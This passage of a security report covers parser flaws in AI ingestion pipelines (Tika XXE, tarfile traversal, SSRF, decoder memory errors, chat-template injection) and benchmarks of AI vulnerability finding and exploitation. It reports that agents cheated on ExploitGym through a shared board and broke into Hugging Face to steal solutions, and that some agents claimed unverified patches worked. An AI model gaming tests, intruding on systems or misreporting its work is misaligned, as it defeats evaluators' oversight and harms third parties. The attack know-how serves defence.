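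XML also turns up inside other formats. A PDF can contain a form in XFA, an XML-based format, so a library that extracts text from PDF forms may pass part of the document to an XML parser. Apache Tika, a Java toolkit that extracts text from many kinds of file, does this. Allison's *CVE-2025-54988* (August 2025) announced a critical XXE flaw in Tika's PDF module that affected versions 1.13 to 3.2.1 and was fixed in 3.2.2. The attacker only had to get Tika to parse a PDF with a malicious form. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-54988* (2025), this could let the attacker read sensitive data or trigger requests to internal systems and third-party servers.

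The same Tika flaw received a second CVE number because the first record listed the wrong packages. Tika comes as several packages that users can update separately. The malicious PDF entered through the PDF module, but the flaw and its fix were in the core package, according to *CVE-2025-66516 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database. Users who had updated the PDF module but not the core were still vulnerable. The first record also omitted the differently named package that contains the PDF parser in Tika 1.x.

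The second record appeared on 4 December 2025, about 15 weeks after the first. In the meantime, a tool that compared installed packages with the public record could have marked a vulnerable worker as safe. A "not affected" statement based on the component's absence would have been wrong for Tika 1.x, which included the parser under another name.

Tika would fit into the parse stage of the invoice pipeline. A supplier's PDF could then make the worker read its own configuration files, and if the contents ended up in the extracted text, the model would receive them as part of the invoice. The supplier would still need some way to get the text back, such as an automatic reply that quotes the document. Requests to internal systems are harder to contain because some do damage even if the attacker never sees a response.

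### Archives that write outside their directory

An archive stores a path for each file it contains, and the program that unpacks it creates files at those paths. If the program does not check the paths, an attacker can choose one that leads out of the intended directory and overwrite a file elsewhere. This attack, called path traversal, can lead to code execution because the overwritten file may be a script or configuration file that another program uses later.

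The tar format is especially hard to handle safely because it serves very different purposes. People use it to back up whole Unix machines, which requires preserving permissions, links to other files and special files that represent devices. They also use it to distribute datasets and source code, which need few of these features. Python's tarfile module originally followed whatever the archive specified.

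The module's best-known flaw, CVE-2007-4559, let a malicious archive overwrite any file that the extracting program could write to, if that program called the standard extraction functions without adding its own checks. INCIBE's *CVE-2007-4559* (2007) lists the flaw's severity as 6.8 (medium) under CVSS version 2 and 9.8 (critical) under version 3.

In 2007, a maintainer replied that the module "does nothing wrong" because it followed the relevant standards, and added a warning to the documentation. Fifteen years later, researchers at the security company Trellix found the same behavior and at first thought it was new. PortSwigger's *Python path traversal bug from 2007 still present in 350k open source* reports that they estimated 350,000 open-source repositories were affected. In a sample of around 300,000 files that used the module, 61% were vulnerable. Trellix wrote patches for about 11,000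 projects, and one of its researchers noted that most third-party tutorials showed the unsafe method.

Python's developers then changed the module. In *PEP 706*, a formal proposal for the change, Viktorin (2023) points out that the documentation told programmers to inspect archives before extracting them but didn't make clear what to look for. Inspection is also difficult because an early entry in an archive can create a link that changes where a later entry ends up. A program that checks all the names in advance therefore has to work out how each step would alter the disk.

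Python's solution was to run a filter on each entry just before extracting it. The "fully_trusted" filter keeps the old behavior. The "tar" filter removes leading slashes and refuses to write outside the destination. The "data" filter also refuses device files and links that lead outside the destination, and it ignores the archive's file ownership information. Python 3.12 introduced the filters with a warning for programs that did not choose one, and "data" became the default in Python 3.14. ZIP files needed less work because, as Viktorin notes, Python's ZIP module already behaved much like the "data" filter.

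The filters also had flaws. CVE-2025-4517 let an archive write files anywhere the process could, even with the "data" filter on. It affected programs that had chosen the "data" or "tar" filter and programs that relied on the new default in Python 3.14 (NVD, *CVE-2025-4517 Detail*). Python fixed it and three related flaws in June 2025, according to a release announcement on Python's blog (Wouters, 2025). Programs without a filter were outside the flaw's scope but still had the 2007 problem.

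Two more bypasses followed in June 2026. Ulbrych (2026) rated the first, CVE-2026-7774, as medium severity in *tarfile.data_filter path traversal bypass allows writing outside the extraction directory*. Less than three weeks later, Ulbrych announced the second, CVE-2026-11940, in *tarfile extraction filter bypass allows escaping the destination directory* and rated it high. It resulted from an incomplete fix for one of the 2025 flaws and could let an archive read or write files outside the destination.

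The filters are still worth using, since each bypass needs a specially built archive and the original flaw needed only an unusual file name, but they should not be the only defence. Viktorin says the module is unsuitable for untrusted archives without further inspection, even with filters, partly because they do not stop an archive from filling the disk. The proposal suggests extracting into a new, empty directory and using the operating system to limit disk space, memory and processor time.

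According to NVD, the 2025 flaws make little difference to someone installing a Python package from source, because the build process can run the package's code anyway. But an agent reviewing software may unpack a package only to read it, without accepting that risk. For this agent, a traversal flaw brings the risk of inspecting the package closer to that of installing it.

Emails, like archives, contain the names of other files when they have attachments. Unstructured, an open-source library that prepares documents for AI systems and other software, can process emails saved in Microsoft Outlook's MSG format. In versions before 0.18.18, an attacker could use a malicious email to write or overwrite any file that the process had permission to change, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-64712* (2026), which gives the flaw a score of 9.8.

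The Unstructured library did not clean up attachment names before using them to write files. Corgea's *Unstructured has Path Traversal via Malicious MSG Attachment that Allows Arbitrary File* explains that the flaw was reachable only if the program had turned on attachment processing, and that turning it off was one of the workarounds. An accounts agent that runs the library to read attached invoices would have no use for it with attachment processing off. In a February 2026 assessment included in MITRE's *CVE-2025-64712*, CISA found no known exploitation but considered the attack automatable.

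A file-write flaw can also let an attacker exploit other flaws. For example, the attacker could use it to plant the second file that the pdfminer.six pickle attack needs, even if each job has its own directory.

### Image converters that start other programs

ImageMagick, a set of tools for converting images, handles some formats by building and running a command for another program, called a delegate. In 2016, researchers disclosed that this command could include text from the image file, which ImageMagick did not filter properly. An attacker could therefore use a malicious image to add commands. The flaw, CVE-2016-3714, became known as ImageTragick.

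Websites were the obvious targets, because many of them used ImageMagick to resize uploaded pictures. A site was exposed if it passed a user's file to a vulnerable version. Checking the file's extension gave little protection, since ImageMagick could identify the format from the contents and use the matching code even if the file had a photo's extension. ImageMagick's developers corrected the filtering, and administrators could turn off the risky formats in a policy file.

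Unlike HDF5's external storage, this was a bug, because nobody meant for an image file to supply shell commands. But parsers that call outside programs are still common. Apache Tika's *Running Tika in Docker* describes two ready-made container images, a minimal one with only Java parsers and a full one that adds outside tools some parsers call, including GDAL, ImageMagick and the Tesseract OCR engine. A worker that does not need those tools is better off with the minimal image, because a file cannot make a parser start a program that is not installed.

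### Fetchers and server-side request forgery

Many agents accept web addresses as well as files. A component called a URL loader downloads the page and converts it to text. A crawler does the same and then follows the links it finds. Often neither the user nor the programmer chose the address, which may come from a link on a web page, in an email or in a search result.

A worker can usually reach addresses that an outsider can't, such as a database's administration page or an internal service that trusts every request from the company's network. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), the outsider supplies one of these addresses and the worker fetches it. The attack works if an outsider can influence the address, directly or through a redirect, and nothing checks the request's final destination.

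Attackers who exploit a URL loader in a cloud data centre usually target the metadata service, a special address where programs on a virtual machine can look up the machine's settings. The service can also supply temporary credentials for the machine's role, so that programmers do not have to store keys on the disk. In its simplest form it needs no password, because normally only software on the machine can reach it. A URL loader running on the machine can reach it too, so an outsider who gets the loader to fetch the right page may receive credentials that work elsewhere in the company's cloud account, including for storage or databases, with a single web request.

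Agents make it easier for an attacker to benefit from this attack. In a conventional application, the attacker often cannot see the response, because the program only creates a thumbnail or checks whether a link works. An agent fetches a page to read it and report its contents, so the response goes into the model's context and can end up in a summary, an email or a later web request.

A harmless-looking domain name can lead to an internal address, and a public page can redirect the loader to a private one. A program that looks up a name once to check it and again to connect can get two different addresses. The loader should therefore check the numerical address it is about to connect to, and repeat the check after every redirect. Heber and Pourmal give much the same advice for HDF5, where an early check also stops protecting the program if the target changes before the program uses it.

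Even a careful URL loader controls only its own requests. The 2025 Tika flaws could allow SSRF from inside a PDF parser. The fetch stage might download a PDF from a permitted site and pass every check, and the parser could then send its own request to an internal address. The loader cannot block that request, so an operator who wants to limit such requests has to restrict network access for the whole worker.

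### Why an address allowlist does not protect local files

An address allowlist specifies the sites that a worker may contact, and a proxy or firewall blocks outgoing connections to any other site. This can stop a parser from contacting a metadata service, provided that all of the worker's traffic goes through the proxy or firewall.

A firewall that allows connections only to listed destinations does not stop an HDF5 file from referring to a path on the same machine, because the library opens that path through the operating system and no connection leaves the worker. The stolen data can then leave in the worker's normal output, which the firewall allows, as happened when Hugging Face's service returned local files as rows of a dataset. The firewall also does not stop an archive from overwriting a local file, or an XML entity from referring to a local path instead of a web address.

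A worker that parses untrusted files needs limits on which files it can open and which network addresses it can contact. Keeping passwords off the worker is the most reliable way to protect them from local file references. Path restrictions also help, but a rule that lets a program read its own settings may also let it read any keys stored in them.

### Who should refuse the reference

When a harmful file is valid and the library works as documented, the library's maintainers can reasonably say that the application is at fault. The HDF Group points out that HDF5 has no permissions of its own, and the library cannot determine whether a file came from a colleague or a stranger. Tika's developers take a similar view of parsing in general. They work on handling hostile files, but Apache Tika's *Security Model* says the toolkit is not "a security boundary" and tells operators to sandbox it and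 limit its network access. The repeated bypasses of Python's filters support this position, because operators who relied on the library alone would have been exposed each time.

The history of tarfile is also the best evidence against leaving everything to the application. Python's documentation carried a warning for 15 years, and Trellix still found the unsafe pattern in most of the code it sampled. A Trellix researcher, quoted in Dark Reading's *15-Year-Old Python Flaw Slithers into Software Worldwide*, declined to blame any one party and said that using a library safely is often treated as the developer's responsibility. Viktorin considers blame irrelevant. Python was the best place to improve matters, because one change there could reach programmers who had never read the warning.

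An application may also need help to block references to outside data. The h5py maintainers had no direct way to enforce a ban on external storage. Keras's developers wrote their own check and missed virtual datasets. A format's maintainers know all the ways a file can refer to outside data, and it makes little sense for every application to rediscover them.

The HDF Group accepts some of this. Its August post says that "working as designed" does not remove its responsibility, and its *HDF5 beyond the file* describes HDF5 input as "not necessarily inert data". Its audit is somewhat easier on the organization, whose executive director is one of the audit's two authors, and assigns it no immediate action. The only finding that calls for immediate action applies to operators of services that still follow external references automatically, who should contain the problem before the next job and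 within 24 hours of discovering it. Operators can act faster than a library can change, so it makes sense for them to act first, but this should not become a reason to delay the library's controls.

As the tarfile history suggests, if developers must opt in to the planned untrusted-file profile, those who do not know about external storage will not use it. Denying external access to everyone would protect them, but it would break scientific files that depend on it. Python faced the same choice with tarfile and broke compatibility after two versions of warnings. People expect to read HDF5 archives for decades, so a sudden change would do more harm, though a long warning period would reduce it.

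On balance, the library should refuse outside references unless the caller allows them, and the operator should limit what the library can reach if it fails to refuse them. Agents strengthen the case for safe defaults, because an agent writing a short script to open an unfamiliar file will often accept the default or copy an unsafe pattern from a tutorial, whereas a programmer building a fixed pipeline has at least one chance to read the documentation and choose the right setting.

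A company won't learn from a CVE record that its own private worker follows HDF5's external references, as Keras did. The company has to find out which of the formats the worker accepts can refer to other files, addresses or programs, and test how the worker handles those references.

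## Memory errors in native parsers and how well AI finds them

A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes outside the memory it set aside for its data. A file can cause one without naming a function to call or a path to open. If the sizes the file declares do not match the data it holds, a parser that does not check them may write that data into the wrong part of memory. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) cites industry reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla in which memory errors make up more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities.

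### How a decoder writes past the end

Suppose a supplier's invoice includes a logo. The logo's header lists its size as 100 rows of 100 pixels, at one byte per pixel, so the decoder allocates 10,000 bytes of memory and starts decompressing the pixels into it. However, the compressed data holds 120 rows, and the decoder keeps writing until the data runs out. It writes 12,000 bytes, and the last 2,000 overwrite whatever memory follows the allocated block.

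That memory belongs to the same program, which may be using it for another image, some text or its own bookkeeping. The program may crash at once, crash much later in unrelated code, or keep running with corrupted data. At worst, an attacker who chose the extra bytes can make the program run their own code. Reading past the end of a block is also a memory error, and it can disclose secrets. Heartbleed, the OpenSSL flaw in CISA's example, was of this kind.

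A single comparison before each write would prevent the error. Python makes that comparison automatically and raises an exception if a program goes past the end of a list. In C and C++, the programmer has to make it correctly everywhere a decoder uses a number from the file. A large decoder has thousands of such places, many of them in optional features that ordinary files never use.

### Why pipelines written in Python still run C and C++

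The worker in a Python ingestion pipeline runs a lot of C code that the pipeline's programmer may never see, mainly because compiled code is faster. A 12-megapixel color photo has 36 million color values, and decoding takes many operations per value. A plain Python loop would take seconds to do just one simple operation on each value, while compiled code would take a small fraction of that time.

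The other reason is that video, fonts and PDF each have decades of features and odd files to support, and mature C and C++ libraries already handle them. Python packages therefore tend to be thin layers over native code. Pillow, the usual image library, calls separate C libraries for JPEG, WebP and JPEG 2000. OpenCV, a computer vision library, can read video through FFmpeg, a large collection of audio and video decoders written mostly in C.

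Python's checks don't cover native parsers, so a bad memory write in an image decoder can corrupt anything in the Python process that loaded it.

These packages usually come precompiled and include their own copies of the C libraries. An administrator who updates the operating system's copy of a decoder may leave a vulnerable copy in the Python package. An inventory that lists only Python packages will not show the bundled copy.

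### libwebp: one decoder in thousands of products

WebP is an image format from Google, and nearly every program that displays it uses Google's C library, libwebp. In September 2023, Apple's security team and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported a memory error in the library (CVE-2023-4863) that attackers were already exploiting. The decoder allocated memory for its lookup tables based on a precomputed maximum size, but a malformed file could make it build larger tables and write past the end of that memory. To trigger the error, an attacker only had to get a program to decode the file.

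Google fixed the flaw first in Chrome 116.0.5845.187 and then in libwebp 1.3.2. Firefox, Thunderbird, Microsoft Edge and desktop applications built on Electron, a framework that puts a copy of Chrome's engine inside each program, also needed updates. Pillow's prebuilt packages contained libwebp too, and its developers replaced that copy in Pillow 10.0.1. A Python worker that used Pillow to make thumbnails of uploaded pictures was therefore exposed to a flaw that seemed to affect only browsers.

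The public record made this hard to see because it originally described a flaw in Chrome, and someone checking a server with no browser had little reason to read further. Two weeks later, Google published a second identifier, CVE-2023-5129, for the library. The CVE Program rejected it as a duplicate, and the original record now names libwebp as well as Chrome. The first record for Apache Tika's PDF flaw later caused a similar problem by listing the wrong packages. In both cases, a worker's owner needed to know which libraries each product contained, because checking by product name alone gave the wrong result.

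### vLLM: a model server inherits a video library's flaw

Companies that host their own models have to decode any images and video that the models accept. Many use vLLM, an open-source program that runs language models and answers requests to them.

CVE-2026-22778 affects vLLM from version 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* describes an attacker who sends the server the address of a malicious video. The server automatically fetches and decodes the video, which triggers a memory error in the decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format that video files can also use. This can lead to code execution. The attacker needs no account, and nobody has to open anything. Red Hat's severity score of 9.8 assumes both conditions, which fit an automated worker better than the assumptions behind such scores usually do.

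NVD places the memory error in the JPEG 2000 decoder that vLLM uses through OpenCV and FFmpeg, and Red Hat says the vLLM flaw depends on a separately recorded one, CVE-2025-9951. vLLM's own mistake was to return an image library's error message, which contained a memory address, to the sender. Operating systems use address space layout randomization (ASLR) to place a program's code and data at unpredictable addresses, so that an attacker who can cause a memory error does not know where they are. According to NVD, the leaked address cut the number of guesses needed from 4 billion to about eight.

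Someone who assessed either problem alone could reasonably have put off fixing it, because an address in an error message looks trivial and ASLR makes an overflow in a rarely used decoder harder to exploit. CISA's guidance on "not affected" statements does not cover this sort of chained attack. A pipeline can make such attacks harder by logging detailed error messages internally and sending outsiders only a plain refusal.

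Red Hat found no workaround that met its standards, so its customers had to wait for updates. The CVE record dates from 2 February 2026, and on 29 June Red Hat was still adding references to security updates for its products that include vLLM. A flaw in a video decoder has to be fixed in the decoder, then in the library that wraps it, the model server, the vendor's product and the customer's container image. A company whose agent sends only text can avoid the wait by having the server refuse images and video, so that requests can't reach the decoder.

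### What continuous fuzzing has found and missed

Fuzzing is the standard way to look for memory errors. A fuzzer takes valid files, changes them at random, feeds the results to a program at high speed and records which ones make it crash. Most modern fuzzers also keep any changed file that reaches code no earlier file reached, and change it further.

Many memory errors do not cause a crash by themselves. In the logo example, the 2,000 stray bytes might land in unused memory. Developers therefore fuzz a separate build of the program that contains sanitizers, extra checks that stop the program at the first bad read or write. Sanitizers slow a program down too much for most everyday use.

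Google has continuously fuzzed open-source projects since 2016 through a service called OSS-Fuzz. Wang and colleagues' CyberGym paper reports that the service has found over 13,000 vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 projects. Those projects include many of the libraries that ingestion pipelines depend on, and each vulnerability came with a file that reproduces it.

The same paper cites earlier research in which fuzzing took a median of 324 days to reveal a vulnerability in OSS-Fuzz projects. Random changes seldom produce a file that meets several exact conditions at once. A fuzzer also tests only the functions that someone has connected it to. OSS-Fuzz had been testing libwebp for years before attackers exploited CVE-2023-4863. A long record of fuzzing shows that a parser has few shallow flaws left, but it is much weaker evidence about deep ones.

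### Parsers in memory-safe languages

The rules of a memory-safe language prevent these errors, so developers don't have to find them one at a time. Python and Java are memory-safe but often too slow or too heavy for a decoder. Rust gives a programmer about as much control as C++ but checks memory use, partly at compile time and partly at run time. In the logo example, a decoder in ordinary Rust would stop with an error at byte 10,001.

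The best evidence on what memory-safe languages achieve comes from Android. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), which gives Google's most recent figures, reports that in 2025 memory errors fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. Their number fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 (The Hacker News, 2025). Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in safe languages, and left much of the old code in place.

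Vander Stoep also compares vulnerability rates in Rust with those in C and C++. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. These figures imply a 5,000-fold difference, though Google claims only "more than 1000x". The exact ratio is unreliable because one flaw is too few for a stable rate and people have had far longer to find errors in the older code. Still, even if the Rust code had 50 undiscovered flaws, its rate would be about a hundred times lower.

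The one flaw was in CrabbyAVIF, a parser for another image format, AVIF. It was an overflow that could have allowed code execution, according to The Hacker News. The error was in a section of code marked "unsafe", which Rust allows for operations that the compiler cannot check. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe sections. Google fixed the flaw before any public release. Android's memory allocator would also have made it unexploitable, because it surrounds large blocks with guard pages, areas that no program may touch. A write past the end of a block hits a guard page and crashes the program instead of silently damaging other data.

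Chrome's developers have replaced the browser's PNG, JSON and web font parsers with Rust versions. Developers of ingestion pipelines can also use memory-safe parsers for some formats, but the usual libraries for video and PDF are still written in C and C++. Memory-safe languages also don't prevent other kinds of flaw. For example, a malicious form made Tika's PDF parser, which is written in Java, read local files without any memory error.

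Development effort is a weaker objection to Rust than it used to be. At Google, medium and large Rust changes were about a quarter as likely as C++ changes to be rolled back, and Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. But those figures describe new code. A volunteer who maintains a 20-year-old decoder would have to rewrite it before seeing any benefit, and the new version might fail to open files that the old one can.

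### Reproducing known flaws: CyberGym

An AI agent can look for memory errors by reading a parser's source code, guessing where a check is missing and writing a file to test the guess, whereas a fuzzer mutates files without understanding the program.

CyberGym measures part of this ability with 1,507 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz found in 188 projects. In the main setting, the agent receives a short description of a known flaw and the source code from before the fix, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The input must crash the old version, built with sanitizers, but not the corrected one, which shows that the agent hit the intended flaw. According to a study that the paper cites, human experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report.

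The benchmark was hard for every system when it came out in June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 17.9% of the tasks, the best result without extended reasoning, and GPT-5 reached 22.0% with extended reasoning. Most successes were on simpler tasks that needed only a short input.

Scores then rose quickly. Anthropic's Mythos reached 83.1% in April 2026, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber later scored 85.6%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. CGAIG (2026), a governance center with ties to Fudan University, announced in August that the university's Whitzard agent had come second in the world with 91.2%. The security company NSFOCUS achieved the highest of these scores, 95.02%, with an agent that runs on Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model.

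Some of the improvement comes from better tooling rather than better models, and attackers can benefit from both. Tencent (2026) attributes a gap of 15.3 percentage points between two results partly to the design of its multi-agent system, which divides the work among specialized agents and checks their findings.

Small differences between the top CyberGym scores no longer mean much. depthfirst found that some of the remaining failures came from mismatches between a flaw's description, its patch and the expected crash, and argues that an increase from 90% to 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark. depthfirst sells security tools and was building its own evaluations, but its main point is sound. CyberGym's standard task starts with a flaw that someone has already found.

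### Finding and repairing flaws without a description

The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA that ended in August 2025, tested AI systems on the harder task of finding unreported flaws. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source projects, and seven finalist teams entered systems that had to find and repair them without human help. Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

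These systems combined language models with fuzzers and other conventional tools, so the results do not show what a model could do alone. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than flaws that years of testing have missed. The 18 real flaws are better evidence because nobody designed them to be found.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark by some of CyberGym's creators, uses only real flaws. It gives an agent an old version of a project and no hint about what is wrong. The agent has to find a memory error, produce an input that triggers it, and write a patch that stops the crash without breaking the project's own tests. The 920 tasks come from 139 projects with a median of about 613,000 lines of code, and the correct patch typically changes seven lines.

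With a budget of $10 and 90 minutes per task, GPT-5.4 completed the whole sequence on 65.9% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed it on 37.9%, or 62.6% without the spending limit. When the agents were given a crashing input and the crash report, GPT-5.4 repaired the flaw in 87.1% of tasks and Opus 4.6 in 84.1%. Finding the flaw was therefore harder than repairing it, but the models also improved faster at finding it. The older Opus 4.5 had repaired the flaw in 82.3% of a smaller set of tasks, but completed the whole sequence on only 19.2% of them.

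Projects with one memory error often have others, and the agents often found a different flaw from the one on record. GPT-5.4's patch removed the original crash in only 22.2% of the tasks, so about two-thirds of its successes involved a different flaw or a different way of triggering the recorded one.

Memorization does not seem to explain the results. Opus 4.5 did about equally well on flaws disclosed before its training data ended (19.4%) and after (18.8%). GPT-5.2 did worse on later flaws (13.0%) than on earlier ones (21.7%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

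### From a crash to an attack: ExploitGym

An input that crashes a parser can stop a worker without giving the sender control of it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measures whether an agent can gain that control. The benchmark gives the agent a known flaw and an input that triggers it, and the agent has to achieve code execution. The target holds a secret value that the agent can obtain only by executing code. A second AI system then reads the record of the attempt to check that the agent used the intended flaw.

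The 898 tasks cover 520 flaws in ordinary programs and libraries, 185 in V8 (the JavaScript engine in Chrome) and 193 in the Linux kernel. The first group is the most relevant to ingestion pipelines because it includes FFmpeg and similar software. The researchers ran each model for up to two hours per task with standard defences such as ASLR turned off, then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on.

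| Model | All tasks (898), defences off | All tasks, defences on | Programs and libraries (520), defences off | Programs and libraries, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 107 | 25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 71 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 38 | 2 |

None of the other four models solved more than 15 tasks, and none succeeded with the defences enabled. For the best model, the defences reduced the success rate against programs and libraries from about one in five to one in twenty. They place little burden on a worker's owner, so there is seldom a reason to run a parser without them.

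These counts understate what the models could do. Mythos Preview obtained the secret value in 226 tasks, but 69 of those were excluded because it used a different flaw, even though that would still compromise a real worker. It also kept solving new tasks when the researchers extended the time limit to six hours. However, the researchers had arranged for the model companies to turn off their safety filters. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any task.

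Later scores are higher. Neowin reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber reached 39.5%, which would be about 355 tasks. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a group of the hardest tasks that made up 22% of the benchmark in OpenAI's August report, or about 198 tasks. The remaining 700 are not a reliable measure of skill, because agents in those runs also tried to find answers by cheating. They discussed tasks on a shared message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were in the hardest group. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to steal the benchmark's solutions.

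ExploitBench, a separate test with 41 known flaws, also shows a gap between triggering a flaw and exploiting it. Anthropic reports that every language model tested could trigger the flaws, but only models from Claude Opus 4.6 onward made any progress toward an exploit.

Newer tests use harder targets. The security company Irregular ran GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

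### What the scores mean for a hardened parser

Unlike a benchmark task, a hardened production parser runs with operating system defences on, and its maintainers have fuzzed it for years and fixed what they found. The attacker also gets no description of the remaining flaws. A score of 95% on CyberGym therefore does not mean that an agent could break 95% of current parsers. Even CyberGym-E2E, which gives no hints, uses only old versions that had at least one flaw a fuzzer could find.

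The high scores are directly relevant to parsers that nobody has updated, because their flaws have been publicly described and the patches, which are often public too, show exactly which check was missing. Reproducing a flaw from this information is close to CyberGym's main task. If a worker runs a six-month-old image library, attackers can now reproduce a published flaw in it without the five hours of expert work this used to take. Turning the resulting crash into code execution is still harder, as ExploitGym shows, but the gap is shrinking.

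AI can also find and exploit flaws in hardened software. In expert-led tests, GPT-6 Astra combined previously unknown flaws it had found in a hardened browser to escape the browser's sandbox and run commands on the machine, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also went from an unprivileged account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that the model had crossed its "Critical" threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, one way to meet this threshold is to develop working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, using previously unknown flaws.

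Sceptics reply that events so far have not borne out such warnings. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks and its release caused no catastrophe. This is fair evidence against the most alarming predictions, but weaker evidence about any single pipeline, since the public version of GPT-5.5 had safety filters and many intrusions never become public. The argument also predates Astra's results.

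Most ingestion pipelines are much less hardened than a browser, even when they use the same decoder. Chrome decodes web images in a sandboxed process with very limited permissions, so an attacker who exploits the decoder still has to escape from that process. Chrome's protection comes largely from this sandbox, which isn't part of the decoder library, so the same C code inside a Python worker usually runs with all of the worker's permissions.

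Pipelines can also help an attacker by allowing repeated attempts. ExploitGym lets an agent reset its target and try again as often as time permits. A pipeline that restarts a crashed worker and accepts another file from the same sender gives a persistent sender a similar opportunity. Repeated parser crashes on one sender's files should raise an alert and stop further processing.

### How the same ability helps maintainers

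A parser's maintainers can run the same agents on it, with some advantages over attackers. They know the code, can build it with sanitizers and can test a fix immediately. They can also stop once they find a crash, which is usually enough to show that a check is missing. An attacker who wants control of a worker still has to turn the crash into a working exploit, which is still harder for models.

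Wang and colleagues' CyberGym agents found 34 previously unknown flaws, most of them in an open-ended search of 431 projects. They found some by accident, when an input meant to reproduce an old flaw also crashed the latest version. The same experiments showed that more than a dozen old patches were incomplete. This check is useful to maintainers because incomplete fixes have often led to a second CVE record in pdfminer.six, Keras and Python's tarfile. OpenAI has said that it is reporting to the affected maintainers two unknown flaws that Astra used in another test.

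When the CyberGym paper came out, maintainers had patched 10 of the 34 flaws. Agents can also write patches, and they do this better than they find flaws, but their patches need review. Shi and colleagues found that a small fraction of the patches passed every automated test but only added a check at the point of the crash, leaving the underlying mistake in place. Some agents also said that a patch worked when they had not verified it. According to Neowin, OpenAI's tools for GPT-5.5-Cyber sort incoming reports and draft patches for human review. For a library maintained by one or two volunteers, that review may become the slowest step.

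Publishing a fix also helps attackers find the flaw. CyberGym includes an easier setting in which the agent receives the patch, because attackers have long studied patches to learn how to attack unpatched systems. Faster repair upstream therefore helps only those who install the fix quickly. A fix to a decoder like libwebp has to reach the Python package that contains a copy, then the container image that includes the package, then the worker that runs the image. The worker's owner controls the last two steps, and can shorten the period in which a published flaw is still reachable by automatically rebuilding the image when any native library inside it changes and replacing running workers soon afterwards.

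## Templates, loader scripts and logs evaluated as code

Some programs run part of their input as code, so an attacker who can supply that part does not need to exploit a memory error. In AI pipelines, this code may be in a template inside a model file, a script in a dataset repository or a line in a log.

### Filling in a template and supplying one

A template engine fills the marked gaps in a text, called a template, with values. A company can write `Dear {{ name }}` once and have the engine produce a thousand letters. Most engines can also evaluate expressions, and many support conditions and loops. In Jinja2, the usual engine for Python programs, the template `{{ 3 * 4 }}` produces the text "12".

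Template injection occurs when untrusted text becomes part of a template and the engine evaluates it. For example, a supplier might give its company name as `{{ 3 * 4 }}`. If the accounts agent passes this name to the letter template as a value, the engine copies it without evaluating it, and the letter begins "Dear {{ 3 * 4 }}". This is normally safe. But if the programmer pastes the name into the template itself before running the engine, the engine evaluates the supplier's expression on the company's worker, and the letter begins "Dear 12". If the engine gives templates access to the surrounding program, other expressions can lead to code execution.

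The two versions produce identical letters for every ordinary name, so testing with real suppliers would not reveal the mistake. The mistake can also span two programs, when one saves text that includes an outsider's words and the other later loads that text as a template.

Pasting a value into a template is a bug that a programmer can fix. AI pipelines also accept whole templates from outsiders on purpose, which is harder to avoid.

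### Chat templates inside model files

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers that show where each message starts and who wrote it. These markers differ between models, so developers publish a chat template with the model that turns a list of messages into the format it was trained on. The template has to loop over the messages and handle special cases such as tool results, so it is usually written in Jinja2. GGUF, a popular file format for running models on ordinary computers, stores the template in the file's metadata, next to the weights.

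GGUF has no equivalent of pickle's function calls, but a GGUF file's chat template can still allow code execution. According to GitLab, the Python package llama-cpp-python read the template from the file and rendered it with Jinja2 without a sandbox. A malicious model file could therefore run code on the machine that used it. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71 as affected by this flaw, CVE-2024-34359.

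SGLang, a program that serves language models, turned out to have the same flaw two years later. CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, locates the flaw in SGLang's reranking feature, which sorts documents by their relevance to a query. Search pipelines use reranking to decide which documents a model should read. The malicious template runs only when a reranking request arrives, so a test that loads the model and watches for suspicious behavior could miss it.

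Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* gives the SGLang flaw a severity score of 9.8 and lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected. The Hacker News (2026) reported that CERT/CC had received neither a patch nor a reply when it published its advisory in April 2026. More cases are likely because developers have to select Jinja2's sandboxed mode separately in each program that reads chat templates, and Jinja2's basic examples use the ordinary mode.

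### Prompt templates and dataset settings

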